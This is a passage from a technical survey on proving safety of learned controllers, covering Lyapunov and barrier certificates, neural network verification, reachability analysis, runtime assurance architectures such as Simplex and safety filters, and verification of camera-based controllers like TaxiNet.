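For h = 1 − x², the safe set is the interval from −1 to 1, and h′ = −2x·x′ = 2x². Inside the interval, h′ is never negative and −αh is never positive, so the barrier condition holds for any α. It also holds outside the interval if α ≤ 2. A system that starts in the interval therefore never leaves it. Without the controller, h′ would be −2x², which is −2 at x = 1, so the proof would correctly fail.

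### When the controller is still to be chosen

The "control" versions of both functions require only that some permitted action satisfy the condition at each state. Suppose the actuator in the example can produce only −0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.5. The best action pushes x toward 0 at full strength, which gives V′ = 2x² − |x|. This is negative only when 0 < |x| < 0.5. When |x| > 0.5, x moves away from 0 under every permitted action, so V = x² can certify only the states between −0.5 and 0.5.

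A control barrier function and a control Lyapunov function can also require conflicting actions. If an obstacle lies between a robot and its goal, the robot may be unable to move toward the goal, as the Lyapunov condition requires, without violating the barrier condition. In *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) describe the usual compromise, which is to relax the Lyapunov condition when necessary. They warn that the robot may then stop permanently where no safe direction leads closer to the goal.

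A control Lyapunov-barrier function can prove both that a system stays safe and that it approaches its goal. *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) requires a function V that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, at most c on the safe states and greater than c on the unsafe ones. At every state except the goal, some action must achieve V′ ≤ −λV for a fixed λ > 0. Under these actions, a trajectory from a safe state starts with V ≤ c and V only falls, so the trajectory approaches the goal without entering an unsafe state. In the scalar example without the input limit, V = x² with c = 1 meets every condition.

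These conditions contradict each other when safe states surround an obstacle. V would be at most c all around the obstacle and greater than c inside it, so it would have a peak inside, where its gradient is zero and V′ is therefore zero whatever the controller does. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) avoids the contradiction by requiring V to decrease only inside the certified set. That set still cannot surround an obstacle, because a smooth controller that sends robots left on one side and right on the other leaves some point behind the obstacle from which a robot never gets past it.

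Liu builds the combined function from a separate barrier function and Lyapunov function. The main step is to prove that at every boundary state, one permitted action satisfies both conditions. A claim of the form "for every state there is an action" is hard for a solver to handle, so Liu uses Farkas' lemma (a set of linear inequalities has a solution exactly when no weighted sum of them is contradictory) to turn it into a claim about all states and all weights. The final function equals the Lyapunov function deep inside the set and blends into the barrier function near the boundary. The compatibility check took 166 seconds on a two-variable example and 75 seconds on a three-variable power converter. In both cases, the certified region was larger than the one from an older method based on polynomials.

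### Learning a certificate

Dawson, Gao and Fan note that designing a certificate by hand takes intuition and luck. Sum-of-squares programming automates the search, but only for polynomial systems, and it scales poorly. Many researchers therefore represent V or h as a neural network and train it, often together with the controller:

1. Sample states from the region of interest. At each one, compute how badly the conditions fail, for example max(0, V′ + κV), and adjust the networks to reduce the total.
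2. Search the whole region for a state that violates a condition, either by following the gradient of the violation or with a solver.
3. Add any such state to the training data and return to step 1.

This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. It works best when the controller is already nearly right. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried it on a cart-pole and a planar quadrotor without first preparing the controller, and no run produced a certificate that passed any of their checks. They therefore added an earlier training stage that draws states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region of attraction. Random sampling draws too few states from inside when the region is small, and the cart-pole's final region filled less than 1% of the training domain.

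### Why zero training loss is not a proof

Return to the plant x′ = x + u, and suppose that training produces the controller

u = −2x + sin²(10πx)

Suppose the 21 training states are −1, −0.9 and so on up to 1. The sine term is zero at all of them, so the controller agrees exactly with u = −2x, V′ equals −2x², and the loss is zero. But at x = 0.55 the sine term is 1, x′ is 0.45 and V′ is 0.495, so V is rising. A trajectory that starts at x = 1 stalls near 0.957. No trajectory that starts between about 0.001 and 1 ever reaches the target, although the training data contain no sign of a problem.

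More samples would reveal this controller's flaw, but a network can fail between the points of any finite sample. With six state variables, even a grid with this spacing has about 86 million points.

The same gap appears in practice. When Li, Zhong and colleagues ran only their first training stage, every run on both systems passed a test with sampled trajectories, but even a gradient-based search found violations in every certificate. After they added CEGIS, every cart-pole run passed formal verification. In *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), the CEGIS stage stops once fewer than 1% of the states it examines violate the condition and the store of counterexamples has stopped growing. That is a reasonable point to stop training, but the remaining violations could be anywhere. Dawson, Qin and colleagues found small violations in sparse parts of the state space. They cite a theory under which such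 violations cause only temporary overshoots, but acknowledge that good performance does not replace rigorous verification.

### What a verifier adds

A verifier uses the bound propagation described earlier to bound V′ over boxes of states. For u = −2x, V′ lies between −0.72 and −0.5 on the interval from 0.5 to 0.6, so it is negative at every state there. For the faulty controller, any sound upper bound on V′ over that interval is at least 0.495, so the proof cannot succeed.

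The tutorial by Li and colleagues on α,β-CROWN shows how to put control certificates into a form that this verifier accepts. For a Lyapunov function in continuous time, two adjustments are necessary. First, V′ approaches zero near the target, where even slightly loose bounds fail, so the proof leaves out a small set V < c₁. Second, the verifier accepts only boxes, while the sets V ≤ c are usually curved. It therefore checks that every state in a surrounding box satisfies at least one of three conditions:

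V′ ≤ −κV, or V > c₂, or V < c₁

A trajectory could still escape through a side of the box while V was falling, so the verifier must also show that the system does not move outwards at any point on the box's edge where V ≤ c₂. Together these checks prove that every trajectory starting with V ≤ c₂ enters the small set in finite time and stays there. In the scalar example, passing the checks with c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 1 would prove that every trajectory from the safe interval ends up within 0.1 of the target.

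The tutorial treats three other cases in a similar way:

- **Disturbances.** In discrete time, suppose each step satisfies V(next) ≤ (1 − κ)V + ν, where ν limits the effect of the disturbance. If V ≤ ρ and ν ≤ κρ, the next value is also at most ρ, so the set is invariant under every permitted disturbance.
- **Control barrier functions.** If h′ depends linearly on the action and the permitted actions form a polytope, the best action is always at a corner. The verifier then has to check only the corners.
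- **Contraction.** This certificate proves that any two trajectories move closer together, which is useful when a robot must follow a changing path. The condition concerns pairs of states, so it doubles the number of variables.

Li and colleagues also describe certified training, which replaces the loss at sampled points with the verifier's bound on the worst violation in each box. If training cannot push a box's bound past zero, the program splits the box. On the planar quadrotor, the resulting model took a fifth as long to verify as one trained with CEGIS.

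### Recent results

The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues reports the most detailed figures for systems of different sizes. For each controller, the table gives the volume of the region it appears to stabilise, the strongest evidence that it does so, and the time that dReal, an older solver for nonlinear formulas, took on the same proof. Volumes are comparable only between rows for the same system, because the units differ between systems.

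| System | State variables | Volume of region | Evidence | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 57.6 | Proof, 3.9 s | 39,265 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 302.5 | Proof, 3.0 s | 359 s |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 2,947 | Proof, 3.6 s | 1,480 s |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 1,169 | Proof, 3.9 s | 1,709 s |
| Path tracking, large input limit | 2 | 122.0 | Proof, 3.8 s | 114 s |
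| Path tracking, small input limit | 2 | 73.8 | Proof, 3.7 s | 142 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 306.1 | Proof, 76,443 s | No result |
| Planar aircraft with vertical take-off | 6 | 19,100 | No violation found by search | – |
| Ducted fan | 6 | 43,100 | No violation found by search | – |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6.6 million | No violation found by search | – |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | 1.2 billion | Sampled trajectories only | – |

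The time for a proof rises from about four seconds with two variables to 21 hours with four. For the planar quadrotor, α,β-CROWN proved that trajectories starting in a smaller set, V ≤ 0.2, never leave it, but not that they converge. This proof required checking only a very thin band around the set's boundary, yet it took 58 hours. Li and colleagues blame the product of V's gradient and the plant's dynamics, which linear bounds enclose poorly.

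For the full quadrotor, more than a million sampled trajectories all converged, but a search still found states where V fails its condition. The controller may well be good, but V does not certify it. If the samples were independent, they support, with 95% confidence, the claim that fewer than about three in a million starting states fail to converge.

Barrier functions are somewhat easier to verify because there is no need to prove convergence. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) verified six of them for systems with two to four state variables. Five took between 1.7 and 145 seconds, and the sixth took 36 minutes and required about three million regions. dReal took more than 300 times as long on two of the networks and ran out of time on two others, including the largest, which had hidden layers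 of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. The tests ran on an ordinary desktop computer with an old graphics card, so better hardware would probably help.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and the largest safe set

A certificate proves that one set is safe, but a larger set might be safe too. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside learned certificates and set propagation as an approach to ensuring that learned controllers are safe.

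The method treats safety as an optimal control problem. Let ℓ(x) be a safety margin that is negative at unsafe states. Define J(x, t) as the smallest margin that will occur between time t and a final time T if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. Starting from x at time t, the system can stay safe until T exactly when J(x, t) ≥ 0. At the final time J equals ℓ, and a computer works backwards from there with the equation

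min{ ℓ − J, ∂J/∂t + max_u min_w ∇J · f(x, u, w) } = 0

The first term ensures that J never exceeds the current margin. The second keeps J constant along the best trajectory while the worst moment is still to come. To analyse a given controller instead of the best possible one, an engineer replaces the maximum over u with the action π(x).

The scalar plant with |u| ≤ 0.5 and the margin ℓ = 1 − |x| has an exact solution. For a positive starting state x₀, the best action is −0.5, which gives x(t) = 0.5 + (x₀ − 0.5)e^t when x₀ is above 0.5. The state stays below 1 for a period T exactly when x₀ ≤ 0.5 + 0.5e^(−T). The largest safe starting state is 0.684 for a period of one second and 0.525 for three seconds, and it approaches 0.5 as the period grows. A starting state of 0.6 is safe for one second but not forever, so a proof over a short period would not establish whether it stays safe.

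Most systems have no such formula, so the usual method stores J on a grid. With 100 points per state variable, three variables need a million values. Six variables need a trillion values, which take up about eight terabytes, and 12 need 10²⁴, which no computer can store. The grid also introduces numerical error, so the result is a proof only if someone bounds that error. A neural network can approximate J without a grid, but its output needs verification like any other learned certificate.

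### Objections and replies

Failure to find a certificate is hard to interpret, because the system may be unsafe, the network may be too small, or the training may have gone wrong. Better training reduces this problem but does not remove it. Even a counterexample can disprove a candidate V without showing that the controller ever fails.

Another complaint is that verified regions are too small to be useful. This was often because earlier methods fixed the training box in advance, and the certified set could not extend past it. Li, Zhong and colleagues let the box grow to include the paths of converging trajectories. Their verified regions for two-variable systems were 2.3 to 6 times as large as the best earlier ones, and the cart-pole's was about 330 times as large. Their planar quadrotor region was about 150,000 times as large, but nobody has verified that region. Even a good certificate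 usually understates what the controller can do. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), the formal proof for a magnetically levitated iron ball with three state variables covers a smaller region than the one the controller appears to stabilise in numerical calculations.

No certificate can remove the physical limits on a system's inputs. In the table, the pendulum's region is 2.5 times as large with the stronger motor. A valid proof must include these limits, as those of Liu and of Vertovec and colleagues do, even though this makes the resulting set smaller. Limits can also be one-sided. An insulin pump can add insulin but cannot remove it, so no dosing rule can undo an overdose.

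The most serious objection is that the proof depends on the plant model. Suppose the true plant in the scalar example is x′ = 2.5x + u instead of x′ = x + u. The controller u = −2x then gives x′ = 0.5x, and the state grows without limit, although the earlier proof contains no mistake. One reply is to make the proof cover a range of plants. For a plant x′ = ax + u, V′ is 2(a − 2)x², so the same V certifies every value of a below 2. Dawson, Qin and colleagues generalise this to plants that depend linearly on several uncertain parameters. If one action satisfies the condition at every extreme combination of parameters, it also satisfies it at every combination in between.

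Some model errors do not fit a list of parameters. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends barrier functions to plants whose equations are slightly wrong. In the scalar example, an unmodelled push w changes the closed loop to x′ = −x + w. If w never exceeds 0.8 in size, the interval from −1 to 1 is still invariant. If w can reach 1.2, the state may leave the interval but never exceeds 1.2 in size, so a modest error causes only a modest violation. However, both methods require a bound on the error, which has to come from measurements of the real machine or patient.

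## How can an unverified controller be kept safe while it runs?

The proofs described so far are about the learned controller, and those for whole closed loops have covered only small networks. An engineer can instead leave the controller unverified and add a simpler component that monitors the plant and overrides the controller when safety is at risk. This approach, called runtime assurance, requires proofs about the added component rather than the controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, recommends it as a complement to testing and verification while complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible.

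### The Simplex architecture

Simplex, an influential early design from the 1990s, has three parts. The advanced controller performs well but is unverified. The backup controller is simpler and has been proved to keep the plant safe as long as the plant starts in certain states. A decision module, also verified, switches control of the plant between the two.

The decision module has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the system safe. A car that is five metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second has not crashed yet, but no backup can prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes admissible states, which satisfy the safety limits now, from recoverable states, which the backup can keep within the limits for all future time. The recoverable set R is a forward invariant set of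 the plant under the backup controller. A sublevel set V ≤ c of a Lyapunov function V can serve as R if it contains no unsafe states.

The module checks the state only every T seconds, and the advanced controller can do anything in between. Let h be positive inside R and zero on its boundary, and suppose that no permitted action can reduce h by more than L per second. The rule is then:

keep the advanced controller if h(x) ≥ LT, and otherwise switch to the backup

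If h is at least LT at one check, it cannot fall below zero before the next one, so the backup can still take over. Once the backup is in control, the state stays in R because R is invariant. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves it. The only requirement on the advanced controller is that its actions respect the actuator limits, so the network can be any size and can even keep learning.

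Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and the module checks every 0.1 seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car needs v²/16 = 25 metres to stop. If the advanced controller accelerates fully until the next check, the car covers 2 metres, reaches 20.2 metres per second, and then needs 25.5 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch when the gap falls below about 27.5 metres.

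Designers disagree about how much to prove about the backup controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof. In the scheme described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the computer simulates the backup's next moves, and the system can always return to the last trajectory that passed the check. The backup can then be a neural network too, as in Mehmood and colleagues' case study of groups of simulated F-16s. The decision module is still needed, and it has to work correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex protects only against faults in the advanced controller, so the guarantee fails if the decision module or the backup does not execute correctly.

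### Safety filters

A Simplex switch gives full authority to one controller or the other. A safety filter changes the requested action as little as possible. At every step, it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (u − u_requested)² over the permitted actions u, subject to h′ ≥ −αh

The constraint is the barrier condition from the previous section, with the action u as the unknown. For many plants, h′ depends linearly on u, so the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly enough for use inside the control loop.

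For the plant x′ = u with the limit x ≤ 10, setting h = 10 − x and α = 1 reduces the condition to u ≤ 10 − x. At x = 8, the filter changes a request of 5 to 2 and leaves a request of 1 unchanged. If the controller keeps requesting 5 from there and the filter updates continuously, the state follows x = 10 − 2e^(−t), which approaches the limit but never reaches it.

Digital controllers do not update continuously. If the system holds the action 2 for two seconds, x reaches 12. The action satisfied the condition at the moment of the check, but violated it immediately afterwards, because x had risen. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) therefore adds a margin to the condition. In this example, a positive action u held for T seconds raises x by uT, so the condition holds throughout the interval if

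u ≤ (10 − x)/(1 + T)

For T = 2, the largest permitted action at x = 8 is 0.67, and x ends at 9.33. For T = 0.02, the largest permitted action is 1.96, so a short sampling period reduces it very little. Most plants have no such exact formula. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) uses a general margin that grows with the sampling period, while *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) tolerates a small violation and proves that the state stays in a slightly larger set.

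A predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of actions that begins close to the one the unverified controller requested, respects every limit and ends in a small set of states where a simple controller is known to be safe. It needs no barrier function and takes less preparation than a filter that uses one, but it takes more computation during operation.

### A fighter jet, a small drone and a walking robot

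In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. A human pilot took the place of the learned controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. The backup was a level 180-degree turn. At each moment, the software simulated this turn and took the smallest safety margin along it as h. It then blended the two commands:

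u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

λ is nearly zero far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and rises to 1 at the boundary, where the backup takes over. This method avoids solving an optimisation problem, but it does not make the smallest possible change to the pilot's command.

The jet completed all 14 test points over five flights. It stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push it through both limits, and λ never reached 1 in that test. When the pilot tried to bank across a virtual fence for about 25 seconds, λ stayed close to 1 and the jet flew parallel to the fence. The measured load did exceed the 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g, because the software capped the command at the limit but the real actuators overshot it. This violation came from the difference between the real aircraft and the flight model, which treated it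 as a point mass with simple actuator lag and no wind. Two other drawbacks were that the jet oscillated when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit and that the filter began to intervene relatively far from the floor.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the drawbacks of adding a safety filter to a learned controller. They trained networks to fly a small quadrotor along a figure eight and passed the networks' commands through a predictive filter. The table gives their simulation results. A perfect score is 250, and the last column shows how abruptly the commands change when the filter is on.

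| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 222 | 16.4 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty of 0.1 for violations | 210 | 222 | 4.7 |
| With the filter active, and a penalty for corrections | 214 | 31 | 7.5 |

With the filter on, no controller violated a limit in these evaluations. Adding the filter to an ordinary controller lowered its score by 22 points, but this overstates the filter's own effect. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so no safe controller could have followed the path exactly. The ordinary controller also kept pushing against the limits, which made its flight jerky. Training with the filter recovered 14 of the points and a simple penalty for violations recovered 10, but scores varied by about 14 points between runs. The controller trained with the filter also came to depend on it, and scored only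 31 without it.

On a real Crazyflie drone, the corresponding scores with the filter were 264, 312 and 316 out of 375, this time with a penalty of 1 for violations. The filter's guarantee holds only while the difference between the model and the drone stays within a set bound. The largest measured difference was 0.127, but Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the bound at 0.052 because they considered the larger values outliers. The drone flew well, but the guarantee did not apply on steps where the difference exceeded 0.052.

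Simplex has also worked on a four-legged robot that continued learning while it walked (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025, *Real-DRL*). The system switched to the backup at the edge of a smaller set inside the safe set, which left room for delays in computation, communication and the motors. The backup returned the robot to the inner set and then gave control back to the network, which also learned from the backup's actions. A controller trained only in simulation failed to keep the real robot safe. With the backup, the robot stayed safe through kicks, side pushes and loads of about four pounds dropped on its back. After 20 episodes, or five minutes of walking, the robot walked safely under the network's control with the backup switched off.

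In a simulated course over rough and icy ground, the backup alone finished in 55.5 seconds, while the combined system finished in 45.3 seconds and used 19% less energy. Of two older Simplex-style systems, one fell and the other collided. Mao and colleagues report only one outcome per system, so the comparison doesn't provide failure rates. Still, it shows that a backup can preserve most of the safety benefit without giving up the learned controller's speed.

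### Shields for discrete decisions

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as "go on", "wait" or "turn back". For these, a computer can work out in advance which actions are safe in each state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced this method for learned controllers. Its algorithm takes a specification in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment and produces a shield, which blocks any action that could lead to a violation.

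The calculation treats safety as a game between the controller and the environment. It starts with all safe states and removes every state from which the environment can force the system out of the set, whatever the controller does. Each removal can make other states unsafe, so the calculation repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) calls the remaining states the winning region. The shield permits an action only if the system stays in this region however the environment responds.

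Suppose a drone is k blocks from its charger with b units of battery. Flying one block uses one unit, or two against the wind, and hovering for one step uses one. The drone must never run out of power away from the charger. If the wind can always blow against it, the winning region is b ≥ 2k. With k = 3 and b = 9, flying one block further could leave the drone four blocks away with seven units, when it needs eight. The shield therefore blocks that move but permits hovering or turning back. With b = 10, it would permit all three.

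A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, as *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines it, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. In most of the 2017 experiments, shielding even improved learning. But it requires a model of which actions are dangerous and, like grid-based methods, scales poorly. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) removes the need for corrections by letting the learner choose only from a library of controllers that its designers have already certified. The learner therefore cannot use a better controller outside the library.

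### Checking that reality still matches the model

Simplex, filters and shields all rely on a model of the plant. If the road in the car example is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a switch at 27.5 metres comes too late. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex addresses this by checking whether the model is valid as well as monitoring the controller.

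ModelPlex starts from a model with a safety proof. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains how it turns that model into a test of whether any run of the model could lead from the system's previous state to its current one. ModelPlex reduces this test to a formula that a computer can evaluate while the system runs, and proves that the formula is correct. If the observed change is impossible in the model, the safety proof no longer applies and the system should switch to a fallback. Simplex monitoring, by contrast, covers only the safety of the control decisions, according to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019).

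Suppose that in the car's model, full braking produces a deceleration of between 7.5 and 8.5 m/s². Over one 0.1-second step, the speed should then fall by 0.75 to 0.85 m/s. On the wet road it falls by only 0.4 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm after one step. But the monitor can detect the weak braking only once the car is braking, and by then the car may be too close to the wall to stop. Such a monitor protects the system only if the fallback still works under the conditions that caused the alarm.

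Experiments on a real quadrotor support checking during flight that a safety controller's guarantee is still valid. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), a safety controller supervised a drone that was learning to fly. Without this check, the drone could become unsafe even though the safety controller was running.

### Certifying a small layer instead of the learned part

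*Towards Certifiable Safety in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bansal and Sha, 2025) recommends building a layer of classical software that regulators can certify and that meets the system's safety objectives even when the learned part fails. The proposal depends on safety being a simpler task than the system's whole job. For example, a car can avoid hitting an object without classifying it as a pedestrian or a bicycle.

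*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the car's software failed to detect a large object ahead, and in the fourth it ignored a pedestrian after changing its classification of them. The paper therefore adds a safety layer that finds obstacles in data from LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, using geometry and no neural network. Its only function is to brake if the learned system has missed an obstacle that the car could hit.

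Because the algorithm is simple, they could calculate how tall an object must be for the algorithm to detect it at each distance. This gives a maximum safe speed v. If D is the available stopping distance, a the braking deceleration and L the computing delay, then

D = vL + v²/(2a)

With the simulation settings used, the maximum speed is 17.7 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour. The theorem covers stationary obstacles above a minimum height, and only while conditions such as visibility stay within the assumed limits.

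Bansal and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations, a third of them with artificial detection faults. Below the maximum speed, the outcomes with faults matched those of a car that braked immediately, which is the best any safety layer could do. On 16 clear-weather scenes of real driving data, the algorithm matched 7,402 of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. They inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed them all to inaccurate labels or to one vehicle the algorithm had split in two. The result is encouraging, but successive frames show the same objects, so it amounts to far fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

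### Where the small layer can fail

Bansal and Sha acknowledge that many safety-critical tasks have no certifiable classical alternative. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), about an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow a taxiway, asks whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the network. An aircraft in flight also cannot stop, as a car usually can. For air taxis, *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) promises that the safety layer will prevent specified failures but will only try to keep the flight going. An insulin pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove it, so its recoverable set has to account for insulin already delivered. GlucOS, an insulin system covered later, faces the same problem.

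One response is to learn the safety layer as well. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes learned filters that keep a four-legged robot upright while people pull hard on it. The robot has 36 state variables, far more than grid-based methods can handle. But such a filter is another unverified learned component. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023) warns that model errors could make its learned drone filter unsafe on a real system. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) found in a test of a delivery robot that the barrier value sometimes became slightly negative, where no invariance guarantee applies. The robot avoided a collision because its designers had added a physical buffer around the obstacles.

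Sometimes a filter has no safe action to choose. Suppose the action in the earlier example sets acceleration, with |u| ≤ 1, and the state is x = 8 with a speed of 3. Stopping takes 3²/2 = 4.5 units of distance and only 2 remain, so no permitted action keeps x below 10. The barrier function has to include the stopping distance, for example h = 10 − x − v²/2 while the speed v is positive. The set h ≥ 0 is then the recoverable set of a backup that brakes fully, so a filter depends on a backup just as Simplex does. Even with a good barrier function, a disturbance can push the system outside the set. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened their limits so that the optimisation always had an answer. This keeps the drone flying, but an answer that uses the softened limits does not guarantee that the original ones hold.

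*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) points out that giving each component of a large system its own correct Simplex safety layer does not make the whole system safe, because one component's backup controller can break an assumption that another component depends on. The paper addresses this by giving each component a contract that specifies what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return.

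A safety system can override the learned controller too often. Whenever Perception Simplex brakes, the car abandons its journey until the fault is resolved. If this happens often, passengers lose most of the benefit of the learned driver, so its reliability matters even when safety does not depend on it. Frequent intervention doesn't always reduce performance, however. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a shield intervened nearly seven times per mission on average for one drone controller. On one of the five test missions, the shield raised that controller's successes from 6 or 7 out of 36 attempts to 19 or 20. Most of the unshielded attempts had failed, so there was little performance to lose.

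A safety filter can permit an unsafe action if its information is wrong or out of date. The filter calculates its limit from the measured state, so if the sensor reads 8 when x is 9, it permits an action of 2 when the correct limit is 1. The LiDAR layer has the same weakness because fog shortens its detection range. Information can also become outdated between the check and the action. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied commands such as restarting a conveyor belt. If an operator paused the line just after the software had checked a copy of its state, the restart command still went through. In their tests, this happened with pauses from a few milliseconds to more than 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. The only check that prevented it ran inside the controller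 that held the original state, in the same cycle that carried out the command.

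## What can be guaranteed when sensing or the model is uncertain?

Most of the proofs so far assume that the controller receives the true state. An aircraft that steers by camera receives an image instead, and nobody can specify the set of all images the camera might capture of a runway from a given position. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of requiring a network to recognise every image of a car five metres ahead. Those images depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, so the requirement has no precise mathematical form. Bound propagation can't be applied to it because the method needs a defined set of inputs.

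One substitute is to prove that small changes to the pixels of a single image barely change the network's output. Such changes form a box, which verifiers handle well, but the proof does not cover a shadow or a skid mark, which changes many pixels by a lot. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) also point out in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* that robustness on single images does not determine what happens over many steps. They searched for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that would make a taxiing aircraft fail, a method that can find failures but cannot prove that there are none.

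### TaxiNet

The taxiing aircraft has become the standard test case. TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing, estimates two numbers from a camera image: the aircraft's distance p from the centreline in metres and its heading error θ in degrees. Most verification work uses a much smaller version of the network with a simple steering rule:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where φ is the steering angle in degrees. The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline.

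If p is 2 and the aircraft points straight ahead, the rule sets φ to −1.48 degrees and the aircraft turns back towards the centreline. If the network estimates p as −2 instead, φ is 1.48 degrees and the aircraft turns away from the centreline. Safety therefore depends on how wrong the network's estimate can be, and for how long.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from the training images. Their generator takes p, θ and two extra numbers that stand for everything else that varies, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Joining the generator to the perception network gives a function from these four numbers to a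 steering angle, and a verifier can bound that angle.

The analysis divided the state space into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each and computed which cells the aircraft could enter next. From any position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centreline and stayed there. If the aircraft started near the edge and pointed outwards, the analysis could not rule out that it would briefly leave the runway.

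This result holds only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, each reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They also measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. This checks how well the generator covers its training data, but those data did not include other weather or times of day.

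### Composition and unrolling

The cell method loses precision in two ways. Bounding the steering angle separately from the state ignores how the angle depends on the state, as interval arithmetic did for the cart near the wall. Rounding the reachable set up to whole cells then adds area at every step. Cai and colleagues reduce the first error by composition, which treats the generator, controller and plant as one function, and the second by unrolling, which analyses several steps together before rounding. On the taxiing problem, the final set near the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 383 with composition, and to 240 with two unrolled steps.

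The harder test is a car that must brake before it hits a stationary vehicle. The grid has 10,000 cells, covering distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, and the controller acts 20 times a second. Rounding adds far more error here. A car in the farthest and slowest cell moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but even that can take it over the edge of its cell, so the analysis must add the whole next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide. It then adds the cell after that, and so on, until the reachable set includes the obstacle.

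*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) later settled every cell that Cai and colleagues had left open. The first four rows of the table use the same greyscale GAN, while the last row uses colour images and a different generator.

| Analysis | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
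| One step at a time | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
| Two steps unrolled | 384 | 3,463 | 6,153 |
| Three steps unrolled | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Forward and backward analysis combined | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| The same, with colour images | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The collision column makes the controller look worse than it is, because no controller could avoid a crash in nearly a third of the grid. Even with full braking at 7.9 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 57 metres to stop.

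Working backwards from collisions produced 3,774 of the 6,536 proofs. The complete analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, almost all of it on previously unresolved cells. Letting the car decide less often also yields more proofs, and takes less computation. At five decisions a second, Cai and colleagues left only 3.5% of cells unresolved, but the car braked slightly worse, and their simulations found 4.4% more unsafe cells.

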